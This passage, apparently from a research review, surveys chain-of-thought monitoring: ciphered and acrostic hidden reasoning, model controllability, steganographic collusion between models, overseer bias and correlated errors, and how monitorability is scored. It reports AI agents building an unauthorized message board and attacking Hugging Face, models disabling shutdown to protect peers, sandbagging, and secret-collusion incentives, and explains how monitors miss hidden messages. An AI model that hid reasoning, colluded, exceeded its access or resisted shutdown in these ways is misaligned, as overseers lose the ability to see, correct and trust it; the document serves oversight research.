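share of benefit kept = (accuracy in cipher − accuracy without reasoning) / (accuracy in plain text − accuracy without reasoning)

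If a model scores 30% without reasoning, 90% with plain reasoning and 42% with ciphered reasoning, then plain reasoning adds 60 points and ciphered reasoning adds 12, a fifth of the benefit. If the model scored only 30% with ciphered reasoning, that reasoning would not have improved its score.

Guo and colleagues found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their pretraining data, and that more fine-tuning improved this reasoning only slowly. This is reassuring because developers could limit this skill by removing ciphered text from the data, and because the ciphers a model can reason in tend to be well known. A monitor can probably read them too, and if it can't, ordinary software can decode them.

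Ciphered reasoning is also easy to spot. A developer could run a filter like Zychlinski and Kainan's on a chain of thought and treat any long stretch of cipher as suspicious, because few legitimate tasks require a model to reason in a cipher such as ROT13.

For now, models can reason in far fewer codes than they can read, so a monitor could be a good deal weaker than the agent and still follow its reasoning. A guard model can't be as weak, because it has to read whatever the model it protects can read.

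The margin helps only when reading ability is enough to decode the reasoning. A code that a model learned in training, like the codewords for the coin, has a key that even an equally strong reader lacks. The link with pretraining may also weaken, as it did for cipher jailbreaks, which soon worked with invented ciphers too. Models' ability to think in unfamiliar ciphers may improve in the same way, but later.

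### Hiding reasoning in ordinary text

A model would gain more from hiding its reasoning in text that looks innocent, because nothing would signal to the monitor that there was anything to decode. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether models could do this. Each model had to answer a harmless question, such as when it is best to drink coffee, while secretly working on a second task. It had to hide that work in an acrostic, a message spelled out by the first letters of successive sentences.

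*NEST* exists in two versions with different numbers. The first covers 28 models and four datasets, but gives only limited evidence on hidden mathematical reasoning. Five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI produced no correct hidden solutions in a total of 83 trials. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%, and the rate for any one model could be higher because each had so few trials.

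The second version of *NEST*, published at ICML 2026, is much stronger. It covers 34 models and five datasets, and adds a systematic test of hidden reasoning. Its results for that test come from five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and two sizes of GPT-5.4. *NEST* left out Claude Opus 4.7 because that model had failed a preliminary test of encoding messages.

Karpov used arithmetic, sums, simple equations and mazes, and adjusted the difficulty for each model so that the model could solve the problems with ordinary reasoning but not by answering immediately. If a model solved such a problem while appearing to write about something else, hidden reasoning would be the likely cause.

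Two further comparisons guarded against false successes. In one, the model answered immediately, to check for lucky guesses. In the other, it wrote meaningless filler before answering, because earlier research had shown that models can use the extra computation from writing more tokens, even meaningless ones. A correct answer counted as a hidden-reasoning success only if the model had failed the same problem under both conditions.

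The success rate was 11% or less for every combination of model and type of problem. Models were also less accurate when they hid their reasoning than when they wrote filler, and no more accurate than when they answered immediately. In terms of the earlier formula, they kept roughly none of the benefit of reasoning, and composing the acrostic may have used up whatever the extra tokens would have provided. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually caught the models that solved the problems, and the models it missed mostly hadn't solved them.

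The other experiment removed the need to reason. The model received a rule for generating a number sequence, such as counting up by threes, and only had to hide the digits in its answer. Some models did well. With four digits to hide, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right 54% of the time. Guessing would get about 6% of the digits right. In the later version, it hid every eight-digit sequence of single-digit numbers perfectly.

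Accuracy fell quickly as the sequences got longer. Opus 4.5 got 29% of the numbers right with 16 digits to hide and 12% with 50, and almost no model could hide a whole sequence of 16 or more. This channel is very small, since an acrostic carries one letter per sentence and a chain of thought on a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens.

Within that small channel, the monitor was given the question and the answer but no hint about how to look for a message. It missed at least 88% of the encoded answers in every condition, and for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 it missed more than 99% of the answers that hid single-digit numbers. Hidden reasoning is therefore prevented in these tests by the models' inability, so far, to encode and reason at the same time, rather than by the monitor.

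This resembles the overload explanation for jailbreaks, except that here the overload helps the monitor. If limited capacity is the cause, a stronger model should eventually be able to do both, at least on easy problems.

Some newer models are better at hiding digits than their predecessors. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 9% for Claude Haiku 3 to 20% for Haiku 4.5. But GPT-4.1 scored higher than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 said that it couldn't help with hidden encoding but then partly did it.

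The negative result also has an important gap, because Karpov only prompted the models and didn't train them. Models learn to reason well in plain text through extensive reinforcement learning, so it would be surprising if they could reason in acrostics on request. The test also covered only acrostics, and during training a model might develop its own way of hiding information that interferes less with its thinking, as the codewords in the coin experiment did.

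### Whether models can control their chains of thought

A model must be able to control what it writes in its chain of thought before it can deliberately hide its reasoning. Developers call this ability controllability. It is easier to test than hidden reasoning and may give earlier warning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of reasoning that follows the instruction.

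The 13 models in that study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They understood the task, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction while continuing to break it. Telling them they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but not much on new kinds.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat better control, but longer reasoning and more training made control worse. A small Olmo 3 model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the time, this suggested that the methods developers use to make models reason better might also keep the models' reasoning honest.

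Length alone could explain part of the decline. If a model obeys an instruction in each sentence with probability q, its chance of obeying it in all n sentences is qⁿ. If q is 99%, the model obeys throughout ten sentences 90% of the time, but throughout a hundred sentences only 37% of the time. A model that has learned to write longer chains of thought would therefore score worse even if its control over each sentence hadn't changed.

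Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did not fit this pattern. OpenAI compared chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long and found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March range, which didn't hold length fixed, but the comparison among the three models is sound. The improvement appeared on all three benchmarks and all eight types of instruction.

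The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar change in its own test. Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

Astra's controllability also rose over the course of reinforcement learning, which seems to reverse the effect this training had on earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the rise by directly grading Astra's chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause it.

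OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This conflicts with the Olmo result only if reinforcement learning has the same effect regardless of the model and the training tasks. A small model trained only on math problems may have become worse at following instructions, while a frontier model trained on a wide range of tasks may have become better at it.

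A model that can control the style of its chain of thought does not necessarily have the ability to encode its reasoning. A monitor can still read a chain of thought in lowercase, and a model that avoids a few words can usually find others that the monitor would understand. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra filled its chain of thought with unrelated imagery, as instructed, and still answered a trivia question correctly. Trivia depends on recall, so Astra probably knew the answer before it wrote anything and had no reasoning to hide.

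### Developers' tests for encoded reasoning

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning as of March 2026. Its test checks whether the wording of a chain of thought carries information beyond the plain meaning. Researchers collect reasoning from a model after reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the exact wording may have carried information that the paraphrase removed.

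Karpov notes that earlier work of this kind, on Claude 3.7, detected no encoded reasoning. But either result is hard to interpret. The test could miss a code that survives paraphrasing, or one that the base model fails to learn from a limited number of examples. And if the paraphraser drops an ordinary step in the argument, the resulting difference could be mistaken for evidence of a code.

Anwar and colleagues avoid these problems by giving the same text to two readers, but their method has others. Testers have to choose a task with known answers, so they can find only the kind of hidden information they thought to look for. They also have to measure both readers at their best. If they underestimate what the second reader can do, they will wrongly conclude that the text contains a code. A model that knew about the test could deliberately do badly on it, which would lower its apparent gain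 and close the gap between the two readers.

In September, OpenAI reported a different kind of test, in which models had to do an ordinary programming task while secretly solving a hard math problem and hiding the answer in their code. GPT-6 Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem, so it couldn't do them without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

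OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't do complex reasoning in secret. OpenAI's test supports this more directly than Karpov's, because it used a stronger model on problems closer to real work. However, the monitor was told to look for any unrelated mathematics, which made its task easier. In real use a monitor would rarely be told the subject of the hidden reasoning, and Karpov's monitor, which had no such hint, missed nearly every message. Like Karpov, OpenAI relied on prompting. Prompting can show that a model didn't hide its reasoning under certain instructions, but it can't show that training couldn't teach the model to do so.

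Reasoning can also become harder to read when a model is not trying to hide it. UK AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases. Its reasoning was still generally understandable, and context would probably explain some of these phrases. But if honest reasoning often looks strange, strangeness is weaker evidence that a model is hiding something, and a monitor that treats all unreadable reasoning as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

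### Tasks that need no written reasoning

A model doesn't need a code if it can do the work without writing anything down. Suppose that N is the difficulty of the hardest task a model can do with no written reasoning, H the hardest it can do with hidden reasoning, and V the hardest it can do with reasoning that a monitor can read. A monitor can count on seeing useful reasoning only for tasks in this range:

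max(N, H) < difficulty ≤ V

Karpov's results suggest that H was no higher than N for the models in that test, because hidden reasoning did no better than an immediate answer. Astra's failure to hide its work on long math problems suggests the same. So far, steganography hasn't narrowed the range.

However, N is rising fast. UK AISI measured it by the length of the competition mathematics problems that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. That length was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, almost nine times as long. Some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result, but contamination would have to be extensive to explain most of the increase.

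V is probably rising too, so the range as a whole may not be shrinking. That doesn't help much with detecting a particular kind of misbehavior, because its difficulty stays the same while N rises. Once N exceeds that difficulty, a model can carry out the misbehavior without leaving any reasoning for the monitor to read. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to let users turn Astra's reasoning off, but even with reasoning on, a model can write very little.

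OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, but similarly suggests that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a model can do with little reasoning, and half an hour's worth of competition mathematics is no longer a trivial amount of reasoning.

The November study gives a reason to expect N to keep rising. OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. OpenAI cautions that reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability are imperfect measures of how well a monitor can do its job, but it expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Developers could avoid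 a particular architecture or change how they use reinforcement learning, but they can't easily avoid lower perplexity, because the purpose of pretraining is to predict text more accurately.

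## Hidden messages and collusion between models

A monitor offers little protection if the agent it watches can pass messages to another model unnoticed, or if the monitor itself colludes with the agent. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules their designer intended. The paper uses the term secret collusion when the agents also use steganography to make their messages look innocent.

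Systems can collude without planning to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that it may be hard to ascribe any intent to simple systems such as trading algorithms. It also distinguishes explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. For example, two pricing programs that each learn not to undercut the other are colluding tacitly.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

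Suppose a model writes code with a subtle flaw, and a second copy of the model reviews the code and approves it. The flawed code gets through whether the reviewer colluded by deliberately ignoring the flaw or missed it for the same reason that the first copy made it.

Models can also be lenient toward their own work without colluding. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and in one where the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn. The models often rated the action as safer or more correct in the second setting. In one test, the second setting made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed an unsafe instruction planted by the researchers. Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. Khullar and colleagues think the cause probably differs from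 that of deliberate collusion, though the consequences are similar.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, proposes a way to tell a private code from mere likeness. The tester rewords a message without changing its meaning and checks whether the suspected partner now acts differently. The tester then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that lacks its private instructions and notes:

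score = change in the partner's actions − change in the outsider's actions

Because the partner and the outsider are the same model, their shared habits should cancel out. In a simulated market, the score was between 0.48 and 0.59 when two sellers had a code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 when they had none. A monitor that read only one seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets, while one that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets with no collusion. The test can't detect tacit collusion or a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording.

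### What hidden coordination requires

For two models to coordinate secretly through messages, five conditions have to hold:

| Condition | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| The sender can encode a message | Capability, or training in a particular scheme |
| The receiver can decode it | Capability, or training in the same scheme |
| Both use the same scheme | Training and circumstance |
| The overseer notices nothing, or doesn't act | Partly the overseer's capability, partly what it can see and how sure it has to be |
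| Both have a reason to cooperate | Training and circumstance |

Motwani and colleagues show how the last condition can arise from ordinary training. They split an agent's reward into two parts:

total reward = progress toward the goal + reward for keeping to the rules

Suppose an honest agent earns a reward of 5 for progress on its task and 5 for keeping to the rules, or 10 in total. Colluding raises the reward for progress to 8. An agent caught colluding loses the 5 for keeping to the rules and ends up with 8, while an agent that colludes secretly keeps both rewards and earns 13. Training that rewards results and penalizes only detectable violations is enough to favor secret collusion, even if nobody wants deception.

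A cipher jailbreak has fewer conditions than collusion between models. The target has to decode the request and sometimes encode its answer in the same cipher. A guard that can't read the cipher meets part of the overseer condition. The human attacker provides the shared scheme by explaining it in the prompt, and provides the motive by wanting the answer. Greater capability can therefore be enough to make a cipher jailbreak work, as long as the target doesn't also get better at refusing. Two very capable models still won't collude if they lack a common scheme or a reason to cooperate.

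An overseer can read a message correctly and still let it through. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where one model could invite another to take a third player's points, while an overseer read the invitation and could fine the sender. When the invitation was vague, the overseers identified it as attempted collusion in their written reasoning in 81% to 99% of cases. But they imposed smaller fines than for an open invitation, and those that held back cited its possible innocent meaning. The partners accepted vague invitations almost as often as open ones.

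Kaushik and colleagues explain this with two thresholds. Hidden coordination is possible when:

partner's threshold ≤ strength of the evidence < overseer's threshold

In the earlier formula for guards, U_g is high but F is low. A more capable overseer may not do much better if the message is ambiguous, and an overseer with a lower threshold will punish more innocent messages. In other cases, the overseer lacks information that greater capability can't replace. Motwani and colleagues note that some forms of steganography are undetectable in theory if the sender and receiver share a secret key, though the models they tested had only limited ability to use them.

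### Tests of hidden messages

Most tests supply some of the five conditions and measure the others. A high success rate therefore shows what models could do if the supplied conditions held, but it is little evidence of how often those conditions would hold in practice.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) found that, under standard conditions, frontier models could not pass short messages without a monitor noticing. The models could succeed with extra help, including a chance to agree on a scheme, so the lack of a shared scheme was probably part of what had held them back.

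*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), an earlier, preliminary study, was less reassuring. Most of the hidden messages in its tests went undetected, with an accuracy of up to 65% for 24-bit messages, or about five letters. The difference may come from the monitors or from how much help the models had.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reports that some pairs of newer models communicated a fact they had been told to withhold, and a monitor did not notice. Other pairs did no better than chance. The paper suggests that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. That is plausible, but a pair may also stay at chance because it is obeying the instruction.

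All these studies relied on models working out what to do from their instructions or experience. *StegoBench* (2026) instead tested which of 18 known schemes developers could teach a model by fine-tuning. Training worked when a scheme depended on choices of individual words or tokens. In the two schemes that models learned best, between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits were wrong. Schemes that required control over a text's structure or overall statistics were much less reliable, and some collapsed during training.

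In *StegoBench*, small models often matched larger ones on the schemes they could learn, and size was not the main factor. Motwani and colleagues had found in 2024 that the ability to hide messages rose with capability, with a large improvement in GPT-4. These results are compatible because a model without special training has to work out the encoding itself, which takes capability, while fine-tuning can supply the skill directly. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a small model can't hide messages. *Steganography in Large Language Models* (2024) found that hidden signaling can also emerge under training pressure that doesn't directly aim at it.

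### Whether models choose to cooperate

The ability to exchange hidden messages matters only if models use it. *Colosseum* (2026) measured willingness to collude separately from this ability by giving two agents in a larger group a private channel, so they didn't need to hide their messages. It then compared their results with a version in which all the agents communicated publicly. Without prompting to collude, the pair gained an advantage over the group in 58% of the models tested, rising to 79% with prompting.

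The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any advantage above zero counted and noise alone would produce one in about half of the models. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 19 models, in which case at least 11 would show an advantage by chance about a third of the time. The result with prompting is much harder to explain by chance.

In a real case from July 2026, AI agents coordinated without steganography. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that they had set up without permission. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of their messages were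 in abbreviated but readable English.

The agents were able to coordinate because nobody was reading their messages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

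Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve properly, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their task, partly because they thought it would be useful to the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. But some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

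Models may also protect each other when they have no task in common. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), every model tested, from at least six developers, sometimes broke rules to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers do not claim to know why. The models may be imitating human loyalty, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either could matter for oversight, because a monitor's report may lead to an agent being shut down.

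### Choosing an overseer

A developer could monitor a model with a closely related one, such as another model from the same family. The related model may understand the monitored model's text better. For example, GPT-4.1 readers extracted more information from another GPT-4.1's ciphered reasoning than GPT-5 readers did. But a related model may also share the monitored model's blind spots or aims.

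Familiarity with text from its own model family could help an overseer follow that text, but it may also make the overseer more lenient. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how predictable a text was to the model judging it. The average log-probabilities correspond to about 50% per token for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Judges also favored their own family's answers, and the measured preference shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for predictability. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency in a child-safety test, where Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

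The bias also extends beyond families. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers, after allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

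Choosing an unrelated overseer only partly solves the problem, because models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On a larger leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

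Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from a shared weakness. Two models might choose the same wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others, or both might be right and be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Adding more overseers helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

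effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Ambiguous items probably account for some of this, but Kohli estimated that differences in difficulty explained no more than 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family did not remove the shared errors.

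This affects the earlier formula for guards, which assumed that the guard's mistakes were unrelated to the main model's. If the model goes wrong in a share p of cases and the overseer would miss a share q, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = p × q + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If a model and its overseer each err on 10% of cases, 1% of cases get through when their errors are unrelated and 4.5% when the correlation (φ) is 0.39. An overseer that misses 20% of cases would let through only 3.2% if its errors had a correlation of 0.1 with the model's. A less accurate overseer can therefore catch more of the model's errors if its own errors are less correlated with them. These correlations come from judging sentences and may differ for safety decisions.

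Model family only roughly predicts which overseer will make different mistakes. Among Kohli's judges, the correlation between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a second judge from the same family corrected only a fraction of the first judge's biased decisions, but that the best judge from another family depended on the bias.

Kaushik and colleagues compared related and unrelated monitors directly, in a test where Gemini agents tried to identify a secret partner in a group chat. When the agents had received advice on how to signal, a Gemini monitor that read the whole chat afterward caught 82% of the successful pairs and a Claude monitor caught 78%. Without advice, the Gemini monitor caught 22% and the Claude monitor caught 38%, but there were only about 45 successful pairs, so the Claude monitor's lead could be due to chance.

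A developer can measure shared blind spots by giving both models test cases with known answers. Shared aims are harder to detect, because an overseer acting to protect the watched model could judge every test case honestly and withhold a report only when it would have real consequences.

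## Monitors weaker than the agents they watch

A cipher jailbreak fails on a weak model because the model cannot read the request. A weak monitor may be equally unable to read an agent's ciphered reasoning, and so let misbehavior through. Being unable to read the text is one of at least five reasons a monitor can miss misbehavior, and the only one that also protects weak models from attack.

### Five causes of a miss

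Suppose an AI agent does a company's purchasing and favors one supplier, against the company's rules. A monitor could miss this in any of these ways:

| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor cannot read the text | The agent reasons in a cipher | A translation, or a monitor that knows the cipher |
| It reads the text but cannot judge it | The reasoning is in plain English, but the monitor doesn't know the purchasing rules | A more knowledgeable monitor |
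| It doesn't see the evidence | The monitor sees the final order but not the reasoning | More access |
| The agent persuades it | The agent claims that the order was an emergency | Independent facts, or the case against the agent's claim |
| There is no evidence | The agent favors the supplier without ever writing down why | Questioning the agent, or changing how it reasons |

The chance of catching the misbehavior is then roughly:

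detection = E × S × U_m × J × (1 − Q)

E is how often the agent leaves evidence, S how often the monitor sees that evidence, U_m how often it can read what it sees, and J how often it recognizes what it has read as misbehavior. Q is how often the agent persuades the monitor to drop that judgment. Each rate applies only to the cases that remain after the previous one, and the formula leaves out lucky guesses by the monitor.

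A more capable monitor can improve only the last three factors. If the agent leaves evidence in 30% of cases, even a perfect monitor that sees all of it will catch only 30% of the misbehavior.

Researchers already separate some of these causes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes reasoning that leaves out the relevant information from reasoning that includes it in a form the monitor can't read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scores a chain of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models did well on both, but the test measures only how models reason by default, not when they are trying to evade a monitor.

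How much of its reasoning an agent has to write down also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent doing long multiplication, which can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 because the monitor can fill in that step. A weaker monitor shares less of the agent's knowledge, so it may be unable to fill in steps the agent leaves out as obvious, even when a stronger monitor could.

### Testing whether reading is the problem

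To find out whether a monitor is failing because it can't read the text, a tester can put the transcript into plain language and see whether detection recovers. The same monitor reads both versions, with the same instructions. If D is the share of misbehavior it detects, then:

share of misses due to reading = (D in plain language − D in the original) / (1 − D in the original)

When Yang and colleagues' software decoded disguised requests for Llama Guard, the guard's detection rate seems to have risen from about 13% to about 75%. Its miss rate would then have fallen from about 87% to about 25%, which suggests that the disguise accounted for about 71% of the original misses. The rest would have other causes, since the guard also missed some harmful requests in plain English.

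The tester also has to give the monitor harmless transcripts, both in cipher and in plain English. Otherwise a monitor that flags everything in plain English and nothing in cipher would seem to have recovered completely.

The translation can also mislead. A model that rewrites a transcript may add an explanation, such as a note that a payment broke a rule, and the monitor's improvement might come from that explanation. The model may also leave out the incriminating part. Testers can avoid both problems by starting with a plain transcript and encoding it with ordinary software, because they then have an exact plain version to compare. This doesn't work for a private code that a model developed in training, since nobody has the key.

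If detection doesn't recover, the tester can change one other thing at a time: show the monitor more of the agent's work, remove the agent's justifications, or give the plain version to a more capable monitor. If none of these helps, there may be no evidence to find, or the stronger monitor may share the weaker one's blind spots, as models often do.

### Monitorability and its score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. This depends on both the monitor and the agent, because a more capable monitor can get more out of the same reasoning, and some agents' reasoning is easier to understand than others'. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the agent, but its scores still depend on which monitor it used.

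OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an intervention evaluation, testers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the agent. In a process evaluation, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property evaluation, testers can check independently whether the agent did something, such as cheat on a programming task, and see whether the monitor detected it.

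The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 60% of misbehavior and passes 95% of innocent cases scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. One that flips a coin scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if 1% of transcripts contained misbehavior, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

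Monitors with the same score can differ greatly in practice. If the score is the share of misbehavior caught multiplied by the share of innocent transcripts passed, a monitor that catches 60% and passes 95% scores 0.57, and so does one that catches 95% and passes 60%. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained misbehavior, the first monitor would catch 60 of them and raise 495 false alarms, while the second would catch 95 and raise 3,960. A company with few reviewers might be able to use only the first. Anyone choosing a monitor therefore needs to know both rates as well as their product.

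### Longer reasoning, more access and more time

OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But scores were very low on at least one test, which measured whether monitors could detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in two of the company's large training runs, though it might do so at a larger scale.

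In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) found the same when it tested whether monitors could tell that a model's own values had biased its answers. Scores were much lower for every model when the monitor saw only the reply to the user, because the models rarely disclosed the bias there. A monitor may therefore fail in this setting even if it understands everything it sees.

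To study weak monitors, OpenAI had many models watch GPT-5 Thinking and varied how long each monitor reasoned. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models did better when they had more time. In a second comparison, with the smaller o4-mini as the agent, extra time helped the monitor more if it could read the agent's chain of thought.

A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness by giving it more time, provided it has something useful to think about. The extra time may have helped the monitor follow difficult passages or judge them, and these experiments don't separate the two effects.

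Developers can also make the agent easier to monitor. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could be about as capable as a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. This approach uses more computing power and may slightly reduce capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence for this trade-off is limited, because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium one didn't fit the trend.

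Monitors can also gather evidence after an agent has responded. OpenAI asked agents follow-up questions about the property it was monitoring, while the agents could still see their original reasoning. This generally improved detection, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly. The agents revealed more in their reasoning about the follow-up questions than in their answers, which made the reasoning more useful to monitors.

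These results come mostly from models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Problems with the score

Intervention evaluations have a problem with cause and effect. If a model chooses answer B after a hint pointing to B, it might have chosen B anyway. Suppose a model gives an answer with probability p₀ without the hint and p₁ with it. The share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused is then at least:

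R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

OpenAI scores a monitor's true positive rate against R, the share of hinted answers attributable to the hint. If a hint raises the rate of answer B from 20% to 50%, R is (50 − 20) / 50, or 0.6. A monitor that flags at least 60% of the B answers then gets full marks. If it flags a smaller share, its score is that share divided by R, so a monitor that flags 45% gets 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%.

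That is the most favorable interpretation, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*. It assumes that the monitor flagged the answers that the hint caused, when some of the flagged answers might have been B anyway. They prove that the true detection rate lies within this range:

max(0, (F + R − 1) / R) ≤ true detection rate ≤ min(1, F / R)

F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags. In the example, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 75%, and collecting more samples wouldn't narrow the range. The two limits are equal when p₀ is zero, so testers can reduce the uncertainty by using hints that point to answers the model would otherwise never give. OpenAI researchers derived equivalent limits in October.

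The choice of limit can reverse a result. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to describe what influenced it. In one test, the model's score rose by 12.45 points with the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points with the lower one.

Random noise is also a problem. If a hint has no effect on a set of problems, it will still seem to have a positive effect on about half of them by chance. OpenAI originally kept every problem with an apparent positive effect. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little sandbagging left to detect.

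OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to decide which problems show a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 of training onward, too few to report a score.

Hints are also a fairly artificial test of oversight. A model that mentions a professor's hint might not mention that it is sabotaging a program. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations may not be realistic enough, that models may recognize them as tests, and that better-behaved models will leave fewer real failures to measure.

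### When there is nothing to find

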